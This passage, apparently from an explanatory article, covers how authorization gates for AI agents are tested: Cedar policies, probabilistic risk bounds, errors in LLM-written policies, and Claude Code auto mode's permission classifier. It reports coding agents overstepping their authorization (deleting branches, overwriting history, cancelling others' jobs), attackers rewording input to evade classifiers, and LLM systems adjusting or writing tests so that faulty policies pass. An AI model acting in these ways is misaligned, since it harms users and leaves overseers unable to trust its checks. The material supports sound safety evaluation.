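Santos-Grueiro also wrote the rule as a Cedar policy, which gave the expected decision in all 30 synthetic cases. Cedar can therefore decide whether a justification is complete, but other code still has to supply current facts and perform the check and the change as one atomic step. Lean proofs cover the design under similar assumptions, namely that the policy includes every relevant fact, that the sources of those facts are trustworthy, and that every protected change passes through the service that checks it.

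### Facts that are only probably true

Some facts remain uncertain even when the gate has just checked them. An order date comes from a database, but the gate may rely on a classifier to estimate whether a message contains an attack or a file contains personal data. The guardrail scores in AWS's policies are such estimates. AWS announced them on 17 June in *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now supports Bedrock Guardrails in policy* (2026). In an example from AWS, a policy forbids violent content when the classifier's confidence exceeds a fixed threshold.

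Using a threshold to turn each estimate into a yes or no discards information when an action depends on several estimates. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two messages that may contain confidential information, with probabilities of 0.45 and 0.25. If the threshold is 0.5, both pass. But the probability that at least one is confidential is 0.59 if the two are independent, and could be as high as 0.70 if they are not.

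Their method keeps the probabilities and calculates the highest risk consistent with them, without assuming that the events are independent. In another example, an agent removes sensitive data from file A, combines the result with file B, and sends the combined file to an outsider. File A is sensitive with probability 0.9, file B is sensitive with probability 0.2, and the removal fails with probability 0.1. Data leaks if A is sensitive and the removal fails, or if B is sensitive.

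The first of these has a probability of at most min(0.9, 0.1) = 0.1, which happens if the removal fails only when A is sensitive. The total risk is highest if the two kinds of leak never coincide, which gives

0.1 + 0.2 = 0.30.

Assuming independence gives a lower figure:

0.09 + 0.2 − (0.09 × 0.2) = 0.272.

A gate that blocks any action with a risk of 30% or more would stop the transfer under the first calculation and allow it under the second. The difference grows when errors have a common cause. If the agent runs a removal tool with a 10% chance of failure twice on the same file, the tool may miss the same item both times, which leaves the chance of failure at 10%. Treating the two runs as independent would put it at 1%.

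The exact calculation needs a variable for every combination of facts, so 30 facts would require more than a billion. Solko-Breslin and colleagues therefore use a smaller optimization problem that includes only the probability of each fact and of each pair of facts. Every real probability distribution satisfies the smaller problem's conditions, but so do some sets of numbers that correspond to no real distribution. Its maximum can therefore be too high but never too low:

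true risk ≤ exact maximum ≤ calculated maximum.

If the calculated maximum is below the gate's limit, the true risk is too. This guarantee depends on the input probabilities, so the operator has to estimate each classifier's failure rate by testing it on examples with known answers, and use an upper confidence limit. The rule of three is a simple way to calculate this limit when there are no failures in the test.

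The method also assumes that attackers can't change those failure rates. This is a strong assumption for an agent that reads customers' emails, since an attacker can keep rewording a message until the classifier misses it. Solko-Breslin and colleagues suggest that the assumption may hold if only trusted sources supply the classifier's input, or if developers have trained the classifier to resist manipulation.

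They tested the method on recorded sequences of agent actions, including 197 from a set of command-line tasks called Intercode. An action counted as a violation if the exact maximum risk exceeded the gate's limit. These are the shares of violations that each method blocked on Intercode:

| Method | Limit 20% | Limit 50% | Limit 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A yes-or-no threshold for each fact | 71.6% | 70.2% | 93.9% |
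| Random sampling, assuming independence | 60.0% | 70.2% | 63.6% |
| The smaller optimization problem | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The 100% follows from the guarantee. The method also blocked no acceptable actions on Intercode, which is the more informative result. On ATBench, a second set of 377 sequences, at least 98.3% of the actions it blocked were violations. The method took an average of 0.2 to 0.3 seconds on these two sets, compared with a few microseconds for Cedar.

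The tests measured how closely the method approximates the exact calculation, not how many leaks it would prevent. Solko-Breslin and colleagues generated the probabilities at random instead of taking them from real classifiers, and they left out larger cases because the exact calculation would have taken too long.

Long tasks are also a problem. If an agent combines 50 files, each with a 2% chance of being sensitive, the maximum risk is 100%, and the gate would block the transfer at any limit. If the chances were independent, the risk would be about 64%. The operator can reduce the maximum by telling the system which facts are independent or tend to occur together, but the guarantee no longer holds if that information is wrong.

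For differential testing, the harness should record each classifier's estimate and give that same estimate to both evaluators. Otherwise they may disagree only because the classifier returned a different estimate to each. Agreement then shows that both evaluators handle the estimate the same way, but the classifier's accuracy needs a separate test.

### What to compare besides the decision

Testing the whole path from the tool call to the refund requires the generator to produce tool calls, logins and shop records instead of finished requests. The tester can then compare three things besides the decision.

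One thing to check is the request sent. Oathpost's tests place a recorder between each interception point and the decision service. The shop could do the same, and write a separate program that builds the expected request from the original call and the shop's records. Any unexplained difference between the two requests is worth investigating, even if both lead to the same decision. Comparing them would catch the wrong customer, the missing quantity and the old balance, as long as the separate program doesn't use the same parsing code or the same copy of the records as the code that built the recorded request.

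The tester also checks the action the agent executes. A dummy refund tool can record every order and amount it receives without moving money. The tester then checks that the tool ran only after the evaluator allowed the refund, and with the order and amount it approved. Some tests should withdraw an approval or change a balance between the check and the refund, since a test in which nothing changes can't reveal a refund made on expired authority.

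Checking only the final state of the shop's database would miss a change made after permission was withdrawn. In three τ-bench tasks, Santos-Grueiro withdrew permission for a change just before the agent was due to make it. The benchmark's official scoring program gave full marks to 13 runs in which the agent made the change anyway, because it compares only the database, which looked the same as it would have after an authorized change.

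The last of these is the record of each call. Each call should leave exactly one entry in the decision log, and the entry should match the request sent and the answer returned. Each run of Oathpost's tests made 15,146 checks of how its interception points behaved and what they recorded. A missing entry can reveal a call that never reached the evaluator, as with the defect in the hook.

An action that bypasses the gate leaves nothing in the gate's log, so the shop also needs to check the payment provider's records, where it can match every refund to one earlier allow decision for the same order and amount. This check works during ordinary use, whichever route the agent took, but it finds an unauthorized refund only after the money has gone.

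## Whether the policy says what its authors meant

The shop can still pay refunds it meant to refuse if somebody wrote the wrong policy, even when every request describes the refund accurately and the evaluator applies the policy correctly. Cedar's theorems don't protect against this because they concern only what a policy implies.

### A misplaced condition

Suppose a developer at the shop tidies up the refund policies. The amount limit seems to belong with the other restrictions, so the developer moves it from policy 1 to policy 2 and reverses it, because policy 2 forbids:

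```
// Policy 1: refunds the agent may make
permit (
  principal == Agent::"support",
  action == Action::"refund",
  resource is Order
)
when {
  context.now <= resource.placedAt.offset(duration("90d")) &&
  resource.customer == context.sessionCustomer
};

// Policy 2: restrictions
forbid (
  principal,
  action == Action::"refund",
  resource is Order
)
when {
  resource.customer.fraudFlag &&
  context.amountCents > 50000
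};
```

The limit needed a forbid policy of its own. Joined to the fraud flag with `&&`, it now applies only to flagged accounts, and the fraud rule applies only to refunds above $500. For recent orders by the customer in the session, the decisions are:

| Refund | What the shop wants | What the new policies imply |
|---|---|---|
| Ana, $120, no fraud flag | allow | allow |
| Ana, $900, no fraud flag | deny | allow |
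| Ben, $120, fraud flag | deny | allow |
| Ben, $900, fraud flag | deny | deny |

Cedar's Rust code and Lean model both return the decisions in the last column, so comparing them reveals nothing, however many requests the generator produces. (Policy 3, which caps the total refunded on each order, would block Ana's $900 refund but not Ben's $120.)

Equivalent policies would probably also pass the checks in AgentCore's authoring service. *AUTOCEDAR* (Vatsa, Shome and colleagues, 2026) describes these as checks of generic properties, such as whether a policy is valid, has any effect or conflicts with another. Recognizing the misplaced limit as an error requires knowing the shop's rules.

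### Comparing two policies on every request

If the shop still has the old policies, it can find the mistake without running any test requests. A program translates each version into a logical formula that is true for exactly the requests that version allows. A satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver then searches for a request that one version allows and the other denies.

Let *A* mean that the amount is at most $500, *D* that the refund is within 90 days, *S* that the order belongs to the session's customer, and *F* that the account has a fraud flag. The old policies allow a refund when

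*A* ∧ *D* ∧ *S* ∧ ¬*F*,

and the new ones when

*D* ∧ *S* ∧ ¬(*F* ∧ ¬*A*).

The new policies allow a refund that the old ones deny when *D* and *S* hold and exactly one of *F* and ¬*A* does. The solver returns an example, such as Ben's $120 refund. It finds no example of the reverse, which proves that the new policies allow everything the old ones did.

Random testing would probably also find this mistake, but it could easily miss a change from `<=` to `<`, which affects only refunds of exactly $500. The solver would find such a refund at once, and when no difference exists, it can prove that too.

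All of this requires a formal policy on both sides of the comparison. A solver can't compare a Cedar policy with an English sentence, or with the judgement of a language model that decides each request.

The result also depends on the translation into formulas. Torlak reports that the rules for simplifying formulas and handling errors were a source of subtle bugs during development, which the proofs caught. SymCert, Torlak's Lean framework for such analyses, includes a proof that the translation preserves the meaning of Cedar policies. Let *e* be a Cedar expression, *x* a description of the request and records with some values unknown, and *I* the values that the solver chooses. Writing a subscript *I* for filling in those values, the proof combines two equalities:

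compile(*e*, *x*)*ᵢ* = compile(*e*, *xᵢ*) = evaluate(*e*, *xᵢ*).

Substituting values for the unknowns before or after translation gives the same result, and translating an expression with no unknowns gives the same answer as Cedar. Given these two facts, the main proof takes four lines. An earlier attempt in Dafny to prove the whole statement at once took about 8,000 lines and covered only part of the language.

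Turning the solver's answer back into a usable example is harder. Cedar's records contain a finite number of entities, but the solver assigns values to every entity that could exist, and some of those values can be impossible. In Torlak's online learning example, the solver made a course category its own ancestor. SymCert keeps the solver's values for the entities that the policies can reach, removes the ancestors of all other entities, and builds a finite set of records from the result. Torlak proves that these records are valid Cedar data and that the policies behave on them as the solver found.

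With these parts in place, modelling and proving five analyses took one working day. Two check whether a set of policies denies every request or allows every request. The other three compare two sets, checking whether they are equivalent, whether they have no allowed requests in common, and whether one allows every request the other allows. The proofs show that, if the solver is correct, the analyses neither miss a difference nor report a false one.

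Torlak also ran a demonstration tool on eight example applications published by Cedar's developers. In three, it found a policy that was redundant or overshadowed by another. These may be mistakes, since few people deliberately write a policy that has no effect. But a policy that overlaps with no other can still be wrong.

### Policies written from prose

The refund policies had an approved earlier version to compare against, but a model that writes a policy from English rules usually has none. The model may produce a different draft on every run, but the shop saves only one, so testing that draft doesn't require the repeated runs needed to test a model acting as a judge. Before the shop chooses a draft, a solver can compare several, and each difference may point to a sentence that the model interprets in more than one way.

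Judging whether any of the drafts is right depends on where the expected decisions come from, and some studies have no expected decisions. Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026), in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, generated Cedar policies for agents that work with medical records. Gemini 3 Pro wrote the drafts, Cedar's tools checked them for errors and conflicts, and Gemini 2.5 Flash judged whether they matched the source rules. The researchers then replayed recorded agent runs to see which the policies would block.

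On ordinary tasks, the policies blocked 253 of the 259 runs in which the agent tried to write to a record. On tasks meant to provoke violations, they blocked all 99. Mondl and colleagues take the high rates as a sign that their policies cover more of the 88 source rules than an earlier project's handwritten guardrails, which covered 23. However, a policy that denied every write would have scored slightly higher. The two rules that blocked actions most often require the agent to restate the patient's details and obtain confirmation before writing. We can't tell from the block rate whether the agents broke these rules or the translation is too strict. The source rules also may not reflect what a hospital would want, since GPT-5.2 drafted them for the earlier project.

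Other researchers generate the tests along with the policy. In *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies*, Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy (2026) had Claude translate 372 English access rules into Rego. Their system splits each rule into parts, such as who may act, on what and under which conditions, then writes and tests the code. It produced a "correct" policy for 50.3% of the rules, compared with 15.3% when the model received a single prompt. Much of the gap arose because the single prompt produced code for only 77 rules. On those 77, the system scored 90.9% and the single prompt scored 74.0%.

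A policy counted as correct if it compiled, passed a style check and passed two tests, one with a request it should allow and one with a request it should deny. But the system adjusts the tests to fit the policy. Suppose a rule lets only the assigned nurse read a record, and the model writes a policy that lets any nurse read it. The policy should deny a test request from an unassigned nurse, but it allows it. The system treats the test as faulty and changes a field, perhaps the nurse's role, until the policy denies the request. The test then passes and no longer reveals the mistake.

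Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy acknowledge that their measure doesn't establish whether a policy matches the original intention, and they plan to generate the tests separately. They list the assigned-nurse mistake among the typical errors of language models, along with dropping qualifiers such as "for their team" and writing no active rule for a prohibition. Their system does compare the English with the code for two kinds of condition, ownership and status. In very small samples, it included the right condition in all five ownership rules and all nine status rules, while the single prompt did so in two of the ownership rules and five of the status rules.

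### Two models reading the same evidence

Mostofa, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reparo*, separate the two jobs. Their system collects relevant code, comments and documentation from a software project. One model writes a policy from this material, and a model from a different company uses the same material to write test requests with expected decisions. The researchers tried the system on 228 projects that use Cedar, Rego or OpenFGA, which derives permissions from relationships such as ownership and membership. Two people also reviewed 390 of the tests:

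| Language | Decisions that matched the expected ones | Reviewed tests that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| OpenFGA | 98.2–99.6% | 96.9% |
| Cedar | 82.0–86.5% | 93.1% |
| Rego | 76.3–80.2% | 91.5% |

The difference between languages probably comes from the complexity of the rules. About 82% of the OpenFGA tests depended on at most one condition, while more than a third of the Cedar and Rego tests depended on six or more. The shop's refund decision depends on four conditions.

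Faulty tests don't explain all the disagreement. Even if every faulty Cedar test had caused a mismatch, that would account for only about 7 of the 13.5 to 18 percentage points, and the policies would still be wrong on at least one test in about 15. This estimate is rough because the reviewers checked only 130 tests per language, but it suggests that a shop shouldn't deploy such a policy without reviewing it.

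Agreement between a policy and its tests is limited evidence that the policy says what its authors meant. When a policy and a test disagree, Reparo has the test-writing model work out the expected decision again. In a bookstore project, this changed an expected deny to an allow, because a comment in the code gave the user access to that particular book. Reparo doesn't recheck tests that already agree with the policy, so a misreading that both models share goes uncorrected. Mostofa and colleagues acknowledge that the models' errors may be correlated because both work from the same evidence. The tests also exercised only 56% to 70% of the rules in the Cedar policies.

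The evidence can be wrong as well. Reparo instructs the policy-writing model to follow the code when it conflicts with the comments or documentation. If a bug in the shop's code already paid refunds on flagged accounts, the new policy could allow them too. The developers' own policies would not be a reliable reference either, since between 41% and 56% of them, depending on the language, failed validation. Some of these failures had little to do with the rules, though. One project's policies passed once the researchers added a missing configuration file.

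### A target that a reviewer approves

AutoCedar checks the policy against conditions that somebody has approved. For the refund rules, a model would write a short Cedar condition for each sentence, such as the amount limit or the fraud rule. A reviewer, who can be a person or another model, sees each condition in plain English beside its source sentence and approves or rejects it. A program then combines the approved conditions into floors and ceilings. A floor describes requests that the final policy must allow, and a ceiling describes the most it may allow. If *L* is the set of refunds in the floors, *U* the set within the ceilings and *P* the set that the policy allows, a solver checks that

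*L* ⊆ *P* ⊆ *U*.

If the shop's document lists every permitted kind of refund, *L* and *U* are the same. The policies with the misplaced limit would fail the ceiling check, and the solver would return a request such as Ben's $120 refund. AutoCedar sends that request back to the model with an instruction to tighten the policy, and the model revises the policy against the same target.

Vatsa and colleagues tested AutoCedar on 200 English requirements, each paired with a correct policy. AutoCedar's policy allowed exactly the same requests as the correct one in 178 cases, compared with 132 when the same model wrote the policy directly. Three runs didn't finish, and the other 19 produced wrong policies that passed AutoCedar's own checks.

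In those 19 cases, the floors and ceilings were wrong. Most often, the floors required the policy to allow requests that the gold policy denies. This is the refund problem one step earlier, because the solver enforces whatever the reviewer approved. Joining the floors together already gives a policy that passes every check AutoCedar calculates, so whether the final policy is correct depends almost entirely on whether the reviewer approved the right conditions.

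Some misreadings of the intended policy are easy to approve. In the AutoCedar paper's running example, a musician lets band members download an album. If the schema gives each user a role and the condition tests for the role "band member", members of any band can download the album, and no later check can detect the mistake. The correct version links the album to one band and checks that band's list of members.

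The gold policies make these results stronger evidence than agreement between two models would be. The researchers designed and reviewed the rules for 43 application areas, and an ordinary program combined them into policies. A language model then wrote the English requirements from the same formal descriptions, so the expected answers existed before the prose. The test was also easier than real work, as Vatsa and colleagues acknowledge, because English written from a formal description is more explicit than most company documents. They haven't yet evaluated AutoCedar with human reviewers.

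### When the tests share the policy's mistake

Suppose the shop has one model write a refund policy and a related model write the tests, and both misread "within 90 days of the order" as 90 days from delivery. Every test of the deadline will pass. Policy engines can share faults too, but they often give the same wrong answer on only some of the affected inputs, so more tests can still expose the fault on the others. A shared misreading of a sentence affects every test of that sentence, so adding tests doesn't help.

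The risk is greater if the test writer sees the policy. Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, measured a similar effect in ordinary software. They inserted small faults into 145 real updates to the Python projects SciPy, Qiskit and pandas, and kept only the faults that the projects' own tests missed but some other test could detect. Claude Haiku 4.5 then wrote tests from the faulty code without seeing the correct version.

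Depending on the project, 8% to 17% of the tests enforced the fault, meaning they passed on the faulty code and failed on the correct code. Only 2.4% to 4.8% did the opposite and revealed the fault. Ordinary test generators would have discarded even those, because they keep only tests that pass on the code they are given. After the researchers applied later updates from each project's history, 83% to 91% of the fault-enforcing tests still enforced their faults.

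Similarly, a model that wrote tests from the faulty refund policies could record that Ben should get his $120. If somebody later corrected policy 2, that test would fail, and the correction would look like a new bug. A model that sees only the English rules has a better chance of exposing the mistake, so the figures from Charoosaei and colleagues don't apply to such a model.

Human-built references can also fail. Chen (2026), in *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable*, audited τ-bench, the predecessor of the customer-service benchmark used to test LeanGuard and FORGE. To find the correct final state of a task's database, τ-bench's scoring function resets the database and runs a reference solution on it, without restoring the agent's version afterward. The first score is unaffected because the function records the agent's result before the reset. But Chen's test program scored each run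 again after the session ended, so it read a database containing the reference solution instead of the agent's work.

Correcting the fault lowered the agents' success rate over 4,320 runs from 94.3% to 65.5%. Each agent lost between 24 and 34 percentage points, and a different agent ranked first. The fault was in how two pieces of software used the reference solutions, which were themselves correct, and it wasn't apparent from the scores.

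A shop could make a similar mistake if a test refund changed an order's balance before the reference evaluator read it. Testing the harness with known answers can help guard against this, for example by giving it a decision known to be wrong and confirming that it reports a divergence. Chen's checks included controls of this kind and caught 56 of 63 deliberately added defects.

### Independent drafts, examples and summaries

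In their study of AWS policies, Vatsa and colleagues argue that using a language model to write policies is paradoxical. If the specification is complete and unambiguous, an ordinary program can compile it, so the model is unnecessary. If it is ambiguous, there is nothing to check the model's version against. Their argument seems right about checking policies but too pessimistic about writing them. A person can use a model to draft conditions and find open questions, then settle those questions, so the specification can become complete while the policy is being written. Someone who knows the shop's rules still has to judge the result.

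One way to help that person is to get policies from two independent authors, ideally people who haven't discussed the rules with each other. A solver can compare the two policies on every possible request and return an example of each kind of difference. If one author writes `<` and the other `<=`, the manager only has to decide whether the agent should be able to refund exactly $500, without reading either policy. If both authors misread a rule in the same way, as some of Knight and Leveson's students did, the comparison won't reveal it. Models from different companies can replace one or both authors, but they may share more misreadings.

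The manager can also decide a set of example requests without seeing what the policy would do. A small set would cover the main conditions of the refund rules:

- refunds of exactly $500 and of $500.01
- a refund at the last permitted moment and another a second later
- a refund on another customer's order
- a $120 refund on a flagged account.

The $500.01 refund and the refund on the flagged account would both reveal the misplaced limit. For longer policies, a solver can choose the examples. A program makes a small change to the policy, such as deleting a condition, and the solver finds a request that the original and the changed version decide differently. The manager's answer about that request then rules out one of the two versions.

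The two reviewers in the Reparo study spent 30 to 60 seconds on each test, but they sometimes disagreed. Before they discussed their differences, their agreement was 0.76 for Cedar tests and 0.65 for Rego tests, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They could also see the generated policy, which may have influenced their answers.

Examples show individual decisions, whereas a summary can show everything a policy allows. An ordinary model-written summary is risky, because it can read well and still be wrong. PolicySummarizer, the tool that Vatsa and colleagues built for AWS, Azure and Google Cloud policies, checks the summary against the policy. It first calculates an exact pattern for the names of all the resources that the policy allows. This pattern can be unreadable, and in one example it had more than 4,000 characters. A language model shortens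 it, and a program then measures how closely the short version *S* matches the exact one *E*:

similarity = |*S* ∩ *E*| / |*S* ∪ *E*|,

where the vertical bars count the names, up to a fixed length, that match a pattern. If the similarity is below a chosen threshold, the tool shows the exact pattern instead.

The short version matched the exact pattern for 497 of 546 AWS policies but had almost no overlap with it for 27, so checking one against the other is essential. Even a similarity just below 1 isn't safe enough for a security review, because the one file the short version leaves out may be the confidential one. Vatsa and colleagues recommend requiring an exact match in such cases.

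They also asked 41 people to compare two AWS policies that looked different but allowed the same requests. With only the policies' text, 39% correctly answered that the change had removed no access, compared with 93% with PolicySummarizer. Everyone used the plain text first, so practice may explain some of the improvement, but the researchers estimate that it can't explain all of it. The tool currently summarizes only which resources a policy covers, so for the refund policies it would list the orders but wouldn't show that the $500 limit had moved.

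## Permission decisions that no written policy settles

A manager can eventually say whether a policy states the shop's refund rules correctly, but a developer who gives a coding agent a chore has often written no rules. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) gives an example, adapted from the company's incident log, in which a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate line of changes to a project's code, which developers may keep on their own computers or share through a server. The agent listed the branches on the server, selected some by pattern and issued a command to delete them.

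The evaluator has no policy to apply here, although the case is easy to write as a Cedar request with the agent as the principal, deletion as the action and a branch on the server as the resource. The user didn't specify how old a branch must be, whether shared branches and colleagues' branches count, or how much risk is acceptable. The user may be happy to lose finished work that is already part of the main code, but not a colleague's only copy of something unfinished. It is also unclear whether a request to tidy up is consent to a deletion that nobody can undo.

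With no policy, default deny blocks every branch deletion, including the ones the user wanted. A policy that lets the agent delete any branch also allows harmful deletions. The production evaluator and the reference evaluator would agree in both cases.

### How auto mode judges consent

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked the user before running a command or changing a file. Users accepted 93% of these prompts, and Anthropic worried that they had stopped reading them. In auto mode, a second language model, called the classifier, allows or blocks actions in the user's place. Anthropic's *Permission modes* lists auto mode as the starting mode for interactive terminal sessions in current versions.

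The classifier judges actions without a policy specific to the task. Its instructions contain more than twenty general rules about what to block, such as mass deletion of stored data. On consent, the classifier must treat whatever the agent chose on its own as unauthorized until the user says otherwise, so "clean up my branches" doesn't authorize deleting a batch of branches the agent picked.

The classifier works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the second stage reasons before deciding. Both stages receive the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations, which might lead the classifier to a bad decision. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, a person takes over, which limits how often an agent can retry.

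Anthropic published these results in March 2026:

| Test set | Size | Error measured | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls by Anthropic's employees | 10,000 | Harmless calls blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real overeager actions | 52 | Dangerous actions allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
| Artificial attempts to leak data | 1,000 | Dangerous actions allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

An overeager action is one in which the agent tries to help but goes beyond what the user authorized. The second stage removes most of the unnecessary blocks but also results in more misses.

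The 17% comes to about nine of the 52 actions. The exact 95% confidence interval for nine out of 52 runs from 8% to 30%, so the true rate for actions of this kind could be half the published figure or nearly double it. (The first stage's 6.6% doesn't correspond to a whole number of actions out of 52. The rates may therefore be averages over several runs, which would make the interval approximate.)

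The interval also doesn't account for how Anthropic found the 52 actions. Each came from a session in which an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it afterwards, so the sample excludes overeager actions that nobody noticed. The classifier may do better or worse on those. Anthropic doesn't explain how it decided which of the 10,000 ordinary calls were harmless.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. For example, it treated a user's request to "Clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) as permission to overwrite the project's history on the server. Anthropic tried changing the classifier's instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

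### AmPermBench

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on deliberately ambiguous requests. Its benchmark, AmPermBench, has 32 prompts for each of four chores: deleting branches, cancelling computing jobs, restarting services and deleting stored files. The prompts vary in how directly they state the request, how precisely they identify the target and how much damage a mistake could do. One prompt names a single job to cancel, while another says only that the stale jobs in a range of tickets could use attention.

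Under the fixed rule that determined the correct answers, an action was authorized if everything it affected matched the ticket numbers, owner and environment that the researchers had assigned to the prompt. Claude Opus, a language model, applied this rule to each action the agent attempted. A person independently checked 50 of its labels and agreed with 44.

In the 128 prompts, the agent attempted 253 actions that would change something. The results were:

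| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside the authorized targets (142) | 27 | 115 | 81.0% |
| Within the authorized targets (111) | 22 | 89 | 19.8% |

The 95% interval for the miss rate is 73.8% to 87.4%. Reversing all six disputed labels would barely change it. Some kinds of action never reach the classifier. Among the actions that did reach it, the miss rate was 70.3%. With auto mode on, the agent finished 32.8% of the tasks safely, compared with 29.7% when nothing checked its actions.

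Anthropic's 17% miss rate comes from the 52 selected actions, although Ji and colleagues describe it as a figure for production traffic. The two miss rates are averages over very different collections. Anthropic's consists of mistakes that stood out enough for a person to object. AmPermBench places forbidden targets right beside permitted ones and leaves the prompt vague, so it measures performance where the boundary is hardest to find. Neither rate is enough to estimate how much harm to expect, because that also depends on how often the agent oversteps.

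The two evaluations also use different standards for a correct decision. Suppose a user says "cancel my job", and the agent looks through the queue and picks the closest match. Anthropic wants the classifier to block this because the user never named that job. Under AmPermBench's rule, the cancellation is authorized if the job turns out to be the right one, and blocking it is an error. The classifier may therefore have followed its instructions on some of the 22 actions counted as wrongly blocked.

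### Rules that nobody had stated

AmPermBench's rule is precise, but the classifier wasn't given it. When a prompt omits "my" and asks the agent to cancel "the stale jobs", the correct answer under the rule still includes only the user's own jobs. A reasonable colleague might take the request to mean only those jobs, or other people's stale jobs as well.

In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran AmPermBench on newer versions of three coding agents, each with its own permission checker. The agents attempted 143 actions outside the authorized targets. Of these, 132 broke only rules that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent's tools had returned.

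They then added one sentence to each request that stated the missing limits, for example that the agent may delete only files in the development environment that belong to Alex and to the login component. The checkers judged the same recorded actions again:

| Checker | Misses, original request | Misses, limits stated | Wrongly blocked, original request | Wrongly blocked, limits stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
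| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Both kinds of error fell, so the checkers were not simply becoming stricter. Claude Code's figures come from only 24 out-of-scope actions, and its checker missed 13, 10 and 16 of them in three runs under the original requests.

Replacing the checker with a stronger model left misses about the same for Codex and Qwen Code. For Claude Code they fell from ten to one, but only because the stronger model refused to answer at the second stage and the product treats a refusal as a block. The stronger model also blocked 134 of 224 legitimate actions in another test, up from 23. Giving the checker more information about the targets didn't reduce misses overall. The checker can use the fact that a file belongs to Sam only if somebody has said to leave Sam's files alone.

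Stating the limits did not remove every error. Codex's checker rates how well the user authorized an action and how risky it is. In one run with the limits stated, it gave 30 out-of-scope actions a low authorization rating and a medium risk rating, then approved 16 of them, usually because the damage seemed small or reversible. Cedar would not make this mistake because it allows a request for being low-risk only if a policy permits that.

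### What an approval proves

If nobody has stated the rule, a tester could treat the user's own decision as the correct answer. Anthropic's later figures show how little an approval may mean. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users now approve 97% of permission prompts. It also describes an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers, who worked on a coding task in an environment set up for the study. Partway through, the researchers replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded the tester's answer. The classifier judged the same commands:

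| | Tester blocked | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The classifier caught 89% of the dangerous commands, while the testers caught 13.6%. The testers' catch rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

If a tester had used these people's answers as the oracle, the classifier would have scored 23% (it agreed with them on 247 commands), while a program that approved everything would have scored 86%.

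The researchers knew the right answer here because they had planted the command. The right answers were also known for the attacks that an outside company, Apollo Research, wrote to test the classifier. The classifier missed 12% of those attacks before Anthropic strengthened it and 7% afterward. Planted cases are useful for measuring both people and programs, but they have to be clear-cut, so researchers can't use them to decide what "old branches" means.

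The experiment may also make people look more careless than they are, because the testers weren't protecting their own code and nothing bad could happen to them. Anthropic, which sells Claude Code, gives no figure from the experiment for harmless commands that either side blocked. It found a similar pattern in real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. However, users chose their own mode, and a language model graded the harm.

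A rough calculation shows what one answer is worth. Suppose one prompt in 100 is for a dangerous command, and people approve 97% of all prompts and 86.4% of the dangerous ones. The probability that an approved command is dangerous is

0.01 × 0.864 / 0.97 = 0.9%,

hardly less than the 1% before anybody looked. For a rejected command it is

0.01 × 0.136 / 0.03 = 4.5%.

A rejection is better evidence than an approval, though most rejected commands would still be harmless. The results are only tentative because the two approval rates come from different groups of people.

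Developers who are careless about permission prompts can still be careful about other parts of their work. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) found that among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. Claude Code's users also reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval. They seem to pay more attention when asked about the whole task than when asked repeatedly about individual commands.

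### Predicting what a particular person would choose

Phone permissions are a simpler case because most people have an opinion about which apps should have their location. In *Can LLMs Make (Personalized) Access Control Decisions?*, Groschupp, Lain and colleagues (2025) asked 307 people in Britain and the United States to describe their attitude to privacy in their own words and then decide on permission requests from well-known apps. The participants made 14,682 allow-or-deny decisions, and several language models decided the same requests.

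Without any information about the person, the models each agreed with the majority on 75% to 86% of requests. Agreement with individuals was lower because people disagree with one another. GPT-4o matched 66.5% of individual decisions, and 70.4% when given the person's description. Denying every request would have matched about 56%. Personalization raised agreement by up to 55 percentage points for some people and lowered it by up to 33 for others, including people whose choices contradicted their own descriptions.

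A higher score would not always have been better, because a model that copied the participants perfectly would have been less safe. In six of the situations, the app had no good reason for its request, and the researchers expected a denial. Participants denied only 55% of these requests, while the personalized GPT-4o denied 86.5%.

Participants also changed their minds after reading GPT-4o's explanations. They gave feedback on 611 cases where they had disagreed with the model about whether to allow a request. They preferred the model's decision in 49% of these cases and rejected it in 42%. They accepted it more often when the model had been stricter than they were. Groschupp and colleagues point out that they can't tell whether the explanations were right or only persuasive.

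A tester therefore has at least four possible oracles for the same request: the person's first answer, their answer after reading an explanation, the researchers' judgement, and the person's actual phone settings. Participants with Android phones reported permissions they had granted, and in 23% of the 472 comparable cases, they denied the same permission in the study. If people's answers differ this much from their own settings, 70% agreement may be closer to the achievable maximum than it looks.

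### Noisy labels or explicit rules

One response is to accept human labels as an imperfect oracle. The question is what the user wants, and nobody else is in a better position to answer it. Random errors also matter less when a tester only needs an average. Let *w* be the share of actions that are really out of scope, *m* the share of those that a reviewer approves, and *f* the share of the others that the reviewer rejects. The reviewer then rejects a share

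*q* = *w*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *w*)*f*,

so the tester can recover the true share from

*w* = (*q* − *f*)/(1 − *m* − *f*).

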